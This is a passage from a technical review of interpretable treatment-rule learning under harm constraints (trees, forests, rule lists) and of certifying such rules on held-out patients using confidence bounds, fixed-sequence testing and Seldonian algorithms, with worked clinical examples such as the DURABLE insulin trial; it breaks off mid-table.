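*Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2015) treats a learned rule as a hypothesis that clinicians should examine for scientific validity before anyone collects new data to test it. In one example, the paper compares a learned list with a breast cancer rule that Gail and Simon proposed in 1985. Their rule gave chemotherapy alone to patients aged 50 or under with a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less, and chemotherapy plus tamoxifen to everyone else. Gail and Simon had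 chosen these two characteristics by clinical judgement. The list that Zhang and colleagues learned from the trial data gave the same recommendation for 92% of patients, and a doctor can find the differences by reading the two rules side by side.

Others want readable rules for different reasons. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, want the people affected by a policy to be able to audit it, and prefer a simple model to a complex one with explanations added afterwards. Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026), in *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, argue that clinicians are often right to resist standard decision models, which can be both opaque and too simple for messy medical situations. Under a harm limit, readers can also see from a tree which patients bear the harm, because each final group (or leaf) has its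 own rate of adverse events.

The benefit lost by using a tree or list depends mostly on whether a few cut-offs can describe who should be treated. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with ten characteristics, lists beat a regression-based rule when the best possible rule was itself a list (an average outcome of 2.78 against 2.53). When the best rule was a weighted sum of four characteristics, lists scored 2.89 and regression 3.37. Giving everyone the same treatment would have scored 2.00, so lists achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. In the breast cancer trial, lists and regression were almost equal, with 65% and 66% of patients alive and free of disease after three years. In a depression trial, the list used 4 characteristics and the regression rule 24, and the average symptom score was 12.9 under the list and 11.8 under regression (lower is better). Zhang and colleagues call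 that list high quality, but its score is nearly a tenth worse, which is a noticeable loss in exchange for readability.

### Growing a risk-controlled tree

Doubleday and colleagues build a tree that balances benefit against harm. They score each candidate rule by

L(π) = B̂(π) − λ( Ĥ(π) − τ )

where B̂ and Ĥ are the inverse-probability-weighted estimates of benefit and adverse loss. This is the penalised criterion behind the benefit-risk ratio, applied to estimates. To reduce noise, they first subtract from each patient's main outcome the value that a linear regression predicts from her characteristics. This does not change which rule is best.

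For a fixed λ, the term λτ is the same for every rule, so the tolerance does not affect which tree scores highest. It matters only later, when the analyst chooses λ. Reducing harm further also raises the score of a rule already below the limit, which Doubleday and colleagues consider an advantage because patients prefer less risk for the same benefit.

The algorithm tries every cut-off on every characteristic, with both ways of assigning the two treatments to the two sides, and keeps the split with the highest score. It then tries to split each resulting group, in random order. While it works on one group, patients in the other keep their current recommendation, and their outcomes still count towards the score. It stops when no split raises the score or when a group has too few patients.

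The score has to cover everyone because the limit applies to the population average. One leaf of the tree that Doubleday and colleagues fitted to DURABLE assigns lispro mix to patients who averaged 0.084 hypoglycaemic events a day on that treatment. This is well above the limit of 0.063, but the estimate for the whole tree is 0.060. Applying the limit to each leaf would have ruled out that recommendation.

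Doubleday and colleagues allow splits that take the estimated adverse loss above τ, because a tree may have to pass through a bad rule to reach a good one. Suppose there are four groups of equal size and a tolerance of 0.10.

| Group | Risk on control | Risk on treatment | Gain in chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, healthy kidneys | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Under 60, impaired kidneys | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
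| 60 or over, healthy kidneys | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60 or over, impaired kidneys | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The best rule treats only the first group, for a population risk of 0.055. No rule based on a single question stays within the limit. Treating everyone under 60 gives a risk of 0.13, treating everyone with healthy kidneys gives 0.105, and the two opposite rules are worse. A search that enforced the limit at every split would therefore stop and treat nobody. With λ = 1, the penalised search splits on age first, since treating everyone under 60 adds 0.10 to recovery and only 0.08 to risk. It then splits the younger patients by kidney function and finds the best rule.

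A tree grown this way usually has too many branches, some of which only fit noise. Pruning removes the branch whose loss reduces the score least, then repeats this until only the root is left, which produces a series of ever smaller trees. To choose among them, Doubleday and colleagues subtract a penalty α for each leaf and set α by five-fold cross-validation: they divide the patients into five parts, grow trees on four, measure them on the fifth, and rotate. (This α is unrelated to the error level of a certificate.)

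They repeat the whole procedure for a range of values of λ, which yields one pruned tree for each value. They then choose the tree with the most benefit among those whose cross-validated adverse loss is below τ.

### From one tree to a forest

Single trees are unstable because a few different patients can change the first split, and with it everything below. Doubleday and colleagues therefore also grow forests of 500 trees, each on a bootstrap sample (a sample of the same size as the original, drawn with replacement). At each split, the algorithm searches only a random third of the characteristics. The forest recommends a treatment if more than half the trees do, though a cautious user could require 80%.

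Each bootstrap sample leaves out some patients, so the trees grown without a given patient can recommend a treatment for her. Doubleday and colleagues use these recommendations to estimate the forest's adverse loss, then multiply λ by the ratio of this estimate to τ and grow a new forest. If the estimate is 2.42 and the tolerance τ is 2.20, λ rises by 10%. If the estimate is below τ, λ falls. They repeat this until the estimate is within a small distance of τ.

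A forest of 500 trees is too large for anyone to read. As a partial substitute, Doubleday and colleagues measure how much the score drops when they shuffle one characteristic among patients, and they recommend using a forest and a single tree together. But these are two different rules. For DURABLE, they list ten patients chosen to span the range of the forest's votes. At τ = 0.063, the tree and the forest disagree on three of them, all with forest votes between 40% and 52% for lispro mix. A clinic would have to decide which rule to follow, and if it chose the forest, a doctor could not check that rule by reading the tree.

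### Rule lists and fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision, so it can be written as a list. Zhang and colleagues learned such a list for chronic depression. It gives the drug nefazodone to patients with high scores for both physical anxiety and slowed thinking and movement. Of the rest, those with high scores for both general anxiety and disturbed sleep get psychotherapy, and everyone else gets both treatments. Patients who meet the first condition don't need the other two measurements. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe uses of fast-and-frugal trees in fetal monitoring and in deciding who goes to intensive care.

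Lists and ordinary trees differ in what they can express briefly. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that any tree can be rewritten as a set of rules, but writing two rules of three conditions each as a tree may take four levels of splits. A tree that deep can have 16 leaves, far more than the two rules require.

Zhang and colleagues learn a list one clause at a time. They try every condition on one or two characteristics, fix the best one and search for the next. They also continue the search from the reversed version of each clause. "If young, drug A, otherwise drug B" and "if old, drug B, otherwise drug A" are the same rule, but they leave different patients for the next clause. The search stops when the improvement is small relative to its standard error, or after ten clauses.

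Ek and Zachariah adapt this search to a harm limit. They allow one characteristic per question, estimate the harm of each candidate rule, and permit a split only if the estimate is within the limit. They store each tree as it grows, then choose the one with the best estimated main outcome. In data from a trial of small school classes, they limited the share of treated pupils who did not benefit and allowed at most three splits. The rules treated nobody at low limits and everybody at high limits. At limits of 0.35 and 0.40, they found trees with two questions.

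This search needs no penalty λ, and every tree it stores respects the estimated limit. But in the four-group example, it would find no permitted first question and would treat nobody, a weakness that Doubleday and colleagues avoided.

### Optimal trees

All these searches are greedy, meaning that they select the best next question without evaluating what could follow. Mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems containing yes-or-no decisions, can instead search over whole trees. Jo and colleagues use it to find trees that are provably the best of a given depth on the training data, and their method can also include budget limits and fairness rules. The same method should accommodate a harm limit. The estimated adverse loss is a sum over patients, and each patient contributes a fixed amount if the tree assigns her the treatment she received and nothing otherwise, so the limit is one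 more linear inequality.

Recent work has focused on speed and tree shape. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) concerns globally optimal trees of fixed depth for a single outcome. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) first predicts every person's outcome under every treatment, then looks for the tree with the highest total predicted outcome. Questions in the tree can have more than two answers, which often makes it more compact. *CAPITAL* (2021) does use a constraint, but on benefit rather than harm. It looks for the largest group of patients whose average treatment effect reaches a chosen minimum.

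### How often the learned rules meet the limit

Doubleday and colleagues also simulated increasing amounts of data, with 100 repetitions per setting and 20,000 new patients to measure each rule. In scheme A, whose best achievable benefits appeared earlier, the patients to treat fall within a rectangle, which suits trees. At τ = 2.20, the best possible benefit is 3.12.

| Method | Training patients | Mean adverse loss (SD) | Mean benefit (SD) | Rules below 2.20 | Rules below 2.31 |
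|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 500 | 2.173 (0.159) | 2.900 (0.267) | 57% | 76% |
| Tree | 1,000 | 2.199 (0.160) | 2.968 (0.267) | 41% | 67% |
| Forest | 500 | 2.174 (0.088) | 3.002 (0.128) | 64% | 93% |
| Forest | 1,000 | 2.191 (0.077) | 3.054 (0.107) | 48% | 96% |

Doubling the data increased the benefit but made the rules less likely to stay within the limit. The share of rules that exceeded the limit by more than 5% fell from 7% to 4% for forests but rose from 24% to 33% for trees.

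This results from the tuning. More benefit generally comes with more harm, so the most beneficial tree with an estimated adverse loss below τ is usually just below it. For forests, the tuning explicitly aims for the limit by lowering λ whenever the estimate is too far below it. The true adverse loss is then roughly τ plus an estimation error, which is positive about half the time. More data makes the error smaller but no less likely to be positive. With 500 patients, the average tree's adverse loss happened to be 0.027 below the limit, which left a small safety margin. With 1,000 patients, the margin was 0.001.

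Each percentage comes from 100 repetitions, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way. In some other settings the share of trees within the limit rose with more data, but it never came near 90%. Across the settings in schemes A and D, the share within the limit ranged from 41% to 61% for trees and from 48% to 71% for forests. The usual range of about 40 to 60% quoted earlier also covers BR-M and BR-O.

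An optimal tree would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because the search for it considers more trees and allows as much estimated harm as the limit permits. The remedy is a separate test on patients the search did not use.

In scheme D, a readable tree gives less benefit under a harm limit than less readable rules do. The boundary between patients to treat and patients not to treat is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with steps. At τ = 2.25 with 1,000 patients, mean benefit was 0.558 for trees, 0.597 for forests and 0.618 for BR-M, whose linear form suits the problem. In scheme A at τ = 2.50, trees did better than BR-M, with a mean benefit of 3.350 compared with 3.203.

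### The DURABLE reanalysis

Using the DURABLE data, Doubleday and colleagues learned each rule on a random half of the 1,498 patients, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The last column below shows the earlier random-assignment benchmark, with its rate of hypoglycaemia set to match the learned rule's.

| Limit (events a day) | Method | Events a day (SD) | HbA1c reduction (SD) | Random assignment |
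|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | Tree | 0.0638 (0.0061) | 1.79 (0.11) | 1.82 |
| 0.063 | Forest | 0.0643 (0.0035) | 1.80 (0.07) | 1.82 |
| 0.063 | BR-M | 0.0614 (0.0054) | 1.76 (0.11) | 1.81 |
| 0.067 | Tree | 0.0645 (0.0058) | 1.79 (0.12) | 1.83 |
| 0.067 | Forest | 0.0666 (0.0035) | 1.80 (0.06) | 1.84 |
| 0.067 | BR-M | 0.0648 (0.0057) | 1.79 (0.11) | 1.83 |

Trees and forests learned under the stricter limit slightly exceeded it even on average. The same trees had averaged 0.0567 events a day on the patients used for learning, which understated their actual rate by about 11%.

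None of the rules lowered HbA1c more than random assignment did, although Doubleday and colleagues emphasise that forests did better than the other two methods. Giving everyone glargine would have lowered HbA1c by 1.79 points, matching the trees, with less hypoglycaemia (0.0568 events a day). The differences in HbA1c are small enough to be due to chance, so they do not prove that the rules are worse than random assignment, but the reanalysis offers no evidence that choosing the insulin by these rules helps patients.

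The final trees, fitted to all 1,498 patients, give a clinician further reasons for doubt. Limits of 0.063 and 0.065 produced the same tree. Patients with systolic blood pressure below 130 get lispro mix if their diastolic pressure is under 68, and patients with systolic pressure of 130 or above get it if they are shorter than 165 cm. Everyone else gets glargine. Relaxing the limit to 0.067 added a split on blood glucose before lunch and lowered the estimated HbA1c reduction from 1.946 to 1.943, even though a looser limit cannot make the best achievable rule worse.

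Doubleday and colleagues suggest that patients with high blood pressure may eat more at each meal and so gain more from a mealtime insulin. BR-O had ranked systolic pressure only eleventh of 18 characteristics in the same trial. Sex is not among the 18, so height may partly be a proxy for it.

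## Certifying a rule on patients held out of the learning

If an analyst tunes a rule until its estimated harm is just under the limit, its true harm is over the limit about half the time. This problem also occurs outside medicine. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) set the thresholds of detectors for machine sounds and AI-generated images from the estimated error alone, and the true error exceeded the user's limit in 49 to 73% of cases. Ek and Zachariah certify learned rules by testing them on patients held out of the learning.

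### The algorithm

The version below limits a separate adverse loss instead of failure to benefit among the treated. The user supplies a tolerance τ, an error level α and a set of permitted rules. The adverse loss H must have a known maximum, and the propensities must be known. (One more input, the miscalibration bound Γ, allows for wrong propensities. Here Γ = 1, which assumes there is no hidden confounding.)

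1. Split the patients at random into a learning set and a held-out set.
2. Choose a grid of nominal limits t₁ < t₂ < … < t_K. For each limit, search the learning set for the rule with the highest estimated benefit among those whose estimated adverse loss is at most that limit. Call the results π₁, …, π_K. Ek and Zachariah search over short rule lists, but any search will do.
3. For each rule π_k and each held-out patient, compute V = H · 1(A = π_k(X)) / p(A|X). The average of V estimates H(π_k). From the same values, compute an upper confidence bound U_k, which lies above H(π_k) with probability at least 1 − α.
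4. Start from the smallest nominal limit and accept each rule whose U_k is below τ. Stop at the first rule that fails, and discard all the rules after it.
5. Return the accepted rule with the highest estimated benefit in the held-out set.

The nominal limits are used only to produce candidate rules that range from cautious to bold. A rule learned with a nominal limit of 0.08 may have a true adverse loss of 0.07 or 0.11, and the certificate's validity doesn't depend on whether the rule meets its nominal limit.

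In the original version, V counts only treated patients who fail to benefit, and it divides by the share of patients the rule treats. Dividing by a small share makes the bound very loose for rules that treat few people. In a trial with equal allocation and 1,000 held-out patients, a rule that treats 2% of them has an upper bound of 0.23 at α = 0.10, even if every treated patient benefits. If that rule came first in the grid, the procedure would stop there at any tolerance below 0.23. The total adverse loss is easier to certify because it is not divided by the share treated.

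Ek and Zachariah presented a version of the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract still describes a certifiable method for finite samples that limits the same share of treated patients.

### Three upper confidence bounds

Suppose a trial with 1:1 allocation has 1,000 held-out patients, and 40 of those whose treatment matched the rule had the adverse event. Each matching patient has weight 2, so the estimate is 2 × 40 / 1,000 = 0.08. The user wants to certify τ = 0.10 with α = 0.10.

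Here V is either 0 or 2, so the scaled loss V/2 is either 0 or 1, with mean H(π)/2, and the count of 40 events is a draw from a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials. This assumes that each patient was randomised by an independent coin toss, which is only approximately true of trials that balance their arms. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give several ways to bound such a mean in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. Below, n is the number of held-out patients and r is the average of their scaled losses, here 0.04.

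The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

upper bound = r + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

The square root is 0.0339, so the bound on the scaled loss is 0.0739, and doubling it gives 0.148. The margin is wide because the formula allows for a loss as variable as a fair coin flip, and an event that occurs in 4% of patients varies much less than that.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound takes the observed average into account. For each possible true mean R above r, it uses two upper limits on the probability of seeing an average of r or less:

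exp( −n · h(r, R) ), where h(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

e · P( Binomial(n, R) ≤ nr ), where e ≈ 2.718 and nr is rounded up

If the smaller of the two expressions is below α, the data rule out R. The upper bound is the largest R not ruled out. In the example, the binomial expression gives 0.0528 and the exponential one gives 0.0547, so the bound is 0.0528, or 0.106 after doubling.

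When the scaled loss is always 0 or 1, the binomial probability is exact and the factor e is unnecessary. The largest remaining R is then 0.0492, and the upper bound is 0.098, the only one of the three that certifies the rule.

| Bound | Upper bound with 40 events | Most events that would certify τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.148 | 16 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.106 | 37 |
| Exact binomial | 0.098 | 40 |

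Ek and Zachariah suggest the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which suits weights that vary between patients. In a trial with constant allocation and a yes-or-no adverse event, the exact bound is better, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using it for binary losses.

Varying weights loosen the bound, because the analyst has to divide V by its largest possible value before applying these formulas. If some patients had only a 1-in-20 chance of the treatment the rule recommends, that value is 20 instead of 2. With the same estimate of 0.08, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound rises from 0.106 to about 0.19. For bounded losses that are not binary, Bates and colleagues prefer a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas because it adapts to how much the loss varies. It works like a series of bets. For a candidate mean R, a gambler starts with one unit and, before seeing each patient, stakes part of it on that patient's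 loss being below R. If R is the true mean, the bets are fair, so the gambler's wealth has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. The upper bound is the smallest R at which the wealth reaches 1/α.

Counts such as hypoglycaemic episodes have no natural maximum, and Bates and colleagues show that no useful finite-sample bound exists for an unbounded loss without further assumptions. A few patients with enormous counts could raise the mean a great deal yet be missing from the sample. Suppose an analyst holds out half of the 1,498 patients in the DURABLE reanalysis and caps the rate at one episode a day. For a rule that gives everyone lispro mix, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 29 episodes a year to the estimate, which is too many to be useful when the two insulins differ by five or six. A normal approximation, with the trial's standard deviation of 41.6, adds only about 3. But Bates and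 colleagues found that such approximations fall far short of their stated confidence when losses have heavy tails, and these counts may well have them. It is safer to define the loss as a yes-or-no event, such as having more than a set number of episodes.

### Why stopping at the first failure works

Each U_k is valid for one treatment rule, but the procedure tests many and selects the best. The stopping rule preserves the guarantee despite this selection.

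Consider a given learning set. The candidates π₁, …, π_K are then fixed, and so are their true adverse losses, although nobody knows them. If every candidate is within the tolerance, the procedure cannot certify a bad rule. Otherwise, let π_b be the first candidate in the sequence with H(π_b) > τ. The procedure stops at its first failure, so it can reach a later bad rule only by accepting π_b on the way. To certify any bad rule at all, it must therefore accept π_b, which requires U_b < τ. Since τ < H(π_b), the upper bound for π_b would then be below the true value, and that has probability at most α. So

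P( the procedure certifies a rule with H > τ ) ≤ P( U_b < H(π_b) ) ≤ α

This holds for every learning set, and so also on average over learning sets. The rule π_b depends on the learning set and the population but not on the held-out patients, so U_b is an ordinary confidence bound for a rule fixed in advance.

The method is called fixed-sequence testing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) apply it to predictive algorithms of any kind in *Learn then Test*. For each candidate setting, they test the hypothesis that it exceeds the limit, and they accept the setting if a suitable multiple-testing procedure rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α, all the accepted settings are within the limit. Step 5 can therefore use the same held-out patients to pick the most beneficial rule without weakening the certificate. However, the estimated benefit of the chosen rule will be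 somewhat too high, so an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of K candidates at level α/K, in any order. With 50 candidates, the most that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues allow in PLUC, each rule in the example could have at most 30 events instead of 40. Another option is a bound that holds for all candidates simultaneously. In a simulation by Angelopoulos and colleagues with 5,000 data points and 1,000 candidates, such a bound certified none of the candidates.

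Fixed-sequence testing has its own drawback, which depends on the order of the tests. The invented run below illustrates this with the same sample size, tolerance and exact bound as above.

| Nominal limit | Events among matching patients | Upper bound | Estimated recovery | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 21 | 0.056 | 61% | accept |
| 0.06 | 33 | 0.083 | 66% | accept |
| 0.08 | 40 | 0.098 | 65% | accept |
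| 0.10 | 43 | 0.105 | 69% | stop |
| 0.12 | 39 | 0.096 | 70% | discard |

The procedure returns the rule learned at 0.06, which has the highest recovery of the three accepted rules. The last rule has an upper bound below 0.10 and the best recovery in the table, but the procedure cannot use it because it comes after a rule that failed. If the procedure could continue past failures, a bad rule late in the list would have a chance of passing that the proof does not account for.

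Any order is valid if the analyst chooses it without looking at the held-out patients' data, so the analyst can sort the candidates by their estimated adverse loss in the learning set instead of by nominal limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version with several starting points. With two, the analyst tests at level α/2 from each, so an unlucky failure early in the list no longer ends the search.

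The proof covers a single random split. Reshuffling the patients until some rule passes raises the error rate. If a bad rule had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of a bad rule passing at least once in ten attempts would be 65%. Different splits of the same patients are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be above 10%.

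### Ek and Zachariah's own proof

The 2025 version of the paper proves the guarantee differently, with an extra assumption. It follows the proof by Bates and colleagues for prediction sets (sets of possible answers, such as the diagnoses a doctor should not yet exclude). Larger sets miss the right answer less often, so the risk falls as the sets grow. If the risk also changes continuously, it exactly equals the limit at some size. A procedure that starts with large sets and shrinks them must pass that size before it can choose sets that are too small, and it can pass that size only if the confidence bound there is wrong.

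A learned treatment rule can have a lower true adverse loss under a looser nominal limit, especially when the search is greedy. Ek and Zachariah therefore use the rule learned at t = τ as the point where the risk equals the limit. They assume that this rule meets its constraint with equality in the learning set. They then take expectations on both sides and conclude that its true loss also equals τ, and that every other rule's true loss is at most its own nominal limit.

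This last step is wrong in general. Taking expectations would be valid for a rule chosen in advance, but the search chose these rules partly because their estimated losses in the learning set were low. The trees in the DURABLE reanalysis, for example, led to more hypoglycaemia in new patients than was estimated from the learning data. The assumption that the estimate equals τ will also rarely hold exactly, because an estimate made from yes-or-no events changes in jumps.

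The algorithm does not need either step. The fixed-sequence proof requires a finite grid, and Ek and Zachariah use one of 100 or 200 nominal limits in their experiments. The proof does not require equality, a steady rise in risk along the grid, or any relation between a rule's nominal limit and its true loss. The certificate is therefore sound, for a simpler reason than the one the paper gives.

### When no rule passes

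If the first candidate fails, no rule is accepted, and Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the procedure should then abstain. Under Ek and Zachariah's original measure, a rule that treats nobody always meets the limit, because it has no treated patients who fail to benefit. A limit on total adverse loss has no such default, because patients can have adverse events on the control treatment too. A clinic therefore needs a fallback treatment whose adverse loss is already known from other evidence to be acceptable. Without one, it should report that it found no certifiable rule. The certificate does not cover patients who receive an untested fallback.

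A failed test is weak evidence against a rule. In the running example, a rule with a true adverse loss of 0.08, below the tolerance of 0.10, would fail the test nearly half the time.

### The weaker guarantee on average

Ek and Zachariah describe their method for limiting the average loss over datasets in an appendix. They split the patients into three sets and learn the rules on one. For each rule, they use another set to compute a high quantile of V, exceeded by at most a share α of patients, and the remaining n patients to compute the average of V. A rule is eligible if

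( n × average of V + quantile ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ τ

The formula adds one imaginary patient to the average to represent the next patient, and sets her loss equal to the quantile.

This construction fails when adverse events are rare. In the running example, V is zero for 96% of patients. With α = 0.10 the quantile is therefore zero, and the condition requires only that the estimate be below τ. The theorem holds only for future patients whose V does not exceed the quantile, which here means patients with no recorded event. Ek and Zachariah used α = 0.01 for the quantile in their experiments, which avoids the problem for their much more common outcome. Standard conformal risk control uses the largest possible V instead of the quantile. In the example, that gives (80 + 2)/1,001 = 0.082, and it would accept a rule with up to 49 events, compared with 40 for the certificate.

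Another difficulty is that the appendix's proof treats the nominal limit as fixed, although the procedure chooses it using the held-out patients. Suppose every candidate rule has a true adverse loss of 0.105. With enough different candidates, one will nearly always have an estimate low enough to pass, and the average loss of the returned rules will be close to 0.105 instead of below 0.10. Conformal risk control prevents this by requiring each person's loss to move in one direction as the control parameter changes, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies as the key assumption. Treatment rules violate it whenever a stricter limit moves a patient to the treatment that harms her. Angelopoulos (2026) gives guarantees without this condition, but they are looser for unstable algorithms such as single decision trees.

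In simulations with 1,000 learning patients, 200 for the quantile and 800 for the average, the mean treatment risk over 1,000 runs stayed below every tolerance from 0.05 to 0.40. Jin and Egami also give a guarantee that averages over both the data and the next patient, but for a different measure of harm. The certificate is still the better choice for a hospital, and using it means giving up only nine events in this example.

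### Experiments without hidden confounding

All the experiments limit the share of treated patients who do not benefit, with α = 0.10. None limits a separate adverse loss, so only the proof supports the claim that the method extends to such losses.

In the synthetic data, Ek and Zachariah draw two characteristics for each patient uniformly between 30 and 80. Only the first, age, affects the outcome, as described earlier. The probability of treatment falls with age from 62% to 38%. They learn rules with a single question on 1,000 patients, using 200 nominal limits up to 0.5, and certify them on another 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions, at least 90% of the rules stayed within the tolerance at every value they tried.

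This is a fair check of the guarantee because the true risk of every rule is known. But the search is easy here, since the best rule is a single cut-off on age and the risk among the treated rises steadily with the cut-off. The candidates are therefore almost perfectly ordered by risk, and stopping at the first failure loses little.

The Tennessee STAR study randomly assigned pupils to small classes (13 to 17 pupils) or regular ones (22 to 25). Ek and Zachariah take 4,218 first-graders and count a pupil as not benefiting if her total score in mathematics, reading and listening is at or below the median. In each of 100 random splits, they use half the pupils for learning, a quarter for certification and a quarter for evaluation. The rules stayed within the limit as required at every tolerance.

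That result is less informative than the simulation. Each evaluation set has only about 1,055 pupils, so the measured risk is noisy. The 100 splits also reuse the same pupils, so if the sample happened to be unrepresentative, all 100 would be misleading in the same way. A school also could not use all 11 of the characteristics available to the rules when assigning pupils to classes, because days present, days absent and promotion out of first grade describe the year in which the pupils were already in their small or regular classes.

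The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients with acute ischaemic stroke. After excluding a preliminary study and patients with missing outcomes, Ek and Zachariah compare 9,144 patients given aspirin with 9,154 given none. They count death within six months as not benefiting, and the rules may use 23 patient characteristics. The limit again holds at every tolerance, but most of the learned rules switch from treating nobody to treating everybody as the tolerance rises from 20% to 25%.

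Ek and Zachariah attribute this to the small difference between aspirin and no aspirin. The measure is also flawed when a treatment barely changes mortality, because the share of treated patients who die then depends mainly on how ill they were beforehand. A strict limit on that share therefore reserves aspirin for patients who were likely to survive anyway. Limiting a side effect such as bleeding would have been a more natural use of the method and would have tested the claim about separate adverse losses.

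### The cost of splitting, and rare events

Holding patients back leaves fewer to learn from. In the scheme A simulations by Doubleday and colleagues, halving the number of learning patients lowered the mean benefit of trees and forests by only about 2%. The safety margin usually reduces benefit more, because a rule's risk has to be well below the tolerance for the rule to have a good chance of passing. The table below gives the margin for a trial with 1:1 allocation, τ = 0.10, α = 0.10 and the exact bound.

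| Held-out patients | Most events that pass | True adverse loss with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.071 |
| 2,000 | 87 | 0.080 |
| 4,000 | 181 | 0.085 |

Quadrupling the number of held-out patients roughly halves the gap between the true loss and the tolerance. A large held-out set therefore helps more than a slightly better search if benefit rises steeply with the tolerance.

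Certification takes many held-out patients when the adverse event is rare. With 1:1 allocation and α = 0.10, a tolerance of τ requires about 4.6/τ patients even if no matching patient has the event, or 460 for a tolerance of 1% and about 4,600 for 0.1%. Real rules do cause some events, and one whose true loss is half the tolerance needs about 28/τ patients for an 80% chance of passing, or 2,800 and 28,000 at those tolerances.

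Bates and colleagues give more encouraging figures. They say that getting an upper bound within 10% of the true risk takes about 1,000 patients when the risk is 0.1, a few thousand when it is 0.01 and about 10,000 when it is 0.001. These figures may be right for losses that vary little from person to person, but they are much too low for yes-or-no events. For those, a bound within 10% requires roughly 160 observed events, or about 16,000 patients at a risk of 0.01 and 160,000 at 0.001. With 1:1 allocation both numbers double, because only half the patients are assigned the treatment the rule recommends.

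DURABLE is therefore too small to certify a strict limit on severe hypoglycaemia. Half of the reanalysed sample is 749 patients, and even if none of the matching patients had a severe episode, the upper bound would be 0.6% of patients. A quarter of the International Stroke Trial, 4,575 patients, would be slightly too few to certify a limit of 1 in 1,000, even with no events. Samples large enough for such limits mostly come from routine medical records, where treatment is not randomised.

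## Other methods that give a high-probability guarantee

Computer scientists developed much the same certificate while working on a different problem. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) wanted machine-learning algorithms that people without statistical training could use safely. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after the character Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series.

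### Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm works in three stages.

1. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and chooses the probability of it that she will accept. The definition can be a formula, or a set of past records in which she has marked what went wrong.
2. The algorithm searches one part of the data for a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass a test.
3. It tests that candidate on the rest of the data with a confidence bound. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise the answer is "No Solution Found".

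Only one candidate is tested, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. But one unlucky choice of candidate ends the procedure, whereas Ek and Zachariah's method tests rules in sequence and may have accepted some cautious ones before its first failure.

An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the guarantee, because that answer counts as safe, so it also matters how often the algorithm finds a solution. *AI Safety*, a summary by the same group at the University of Massachusetts, describes a test on the grades of 43,303 students. Three standard methods had average prediction errors that differed between men and women by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 with 95% confidence and always found a solution. This was an easy case because it had one simple limit and so many records.

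The group's insulin experiment, a computer simulation, is closer to a treatment rule. People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to work out their insulin dose before a meal, and the right settings vary from person to person. The algorithm looks for settings that are better than the current ones and that, with high probability, do not make hypoglycaemia more frequent. The user marks past records in which blood sugar fell too low and does not need to know which settings caused it. Thomas and colleagues report that their algorithms prevented the dangerous behaviour that standard algorithms caused in their experiments.

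A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, sets up a simulation of this kind in detail. Its calculator uses the formula

injection = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

For a 60-gram meal, a blood sugar of 148 mg/dL, a target of 108, CR = 10 and CF = 20, the dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. With CR = 5 it would be 14.

The baseline is a range that a doctor might propose, with CR from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25. The simulator produced 2,500 days for one virtual adult, drawing a random pair of settings from this range each day. The algorithm looks for a smaller range, a third of the area, that brings blood sugar closer to the target without raising the average penalty for low readings. This penalty grows with the fifth power of the distance below 108 mg/dL, so a reading of 70 has a penalty of 1.2 and a reading of 36 has a penalty of 29. (The tutorial's printed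 formula omits the power, but its code includes it.) Under the baseline, the average penalty was about 5.4.

Limiting this penalty does not quite limit hypoglycaemia, because one reading of 36 counts as much as 24 readings of 70. New settings could therefore cause more mild episodes and still pass. The tutorial also uses an easy patient. Many of the simulator's thirty patients reach physically impossible blood sugar levels within hours at any reasonable setting. The simulator starts each day afresh, whereas a real patient's days affect one another, and ordinary confidence bounds do not account for this dependence.

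### Repeated decisions

In the tutorial, the simulator draws the settings only once a day, which keeps the weights small. The new range covers a third of the old one, so a day whose settings fall in the new range has a weight of 3, and every other day has a weight of 0. If the simulator drew new settings for each of six meals and snacks, a day would have a weight of 3⁶ = 729 when all six draws fell in the new range, and 0 otherwise.

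Inverse-probability weights always multiply in this way over a series of decisions. If patients had a 0.5 chance of each treatment, the weight of a patient who matches the rule doubles at each step. The last column below uses the exact binomial bound with τ = 0.10 and α = 0.10, on the assumption that no matching patient has the adverse event.

| Decisions | Weight of a matching patient | Matching patients per 10,000 | Patients needed for a certificate |
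|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 45 |
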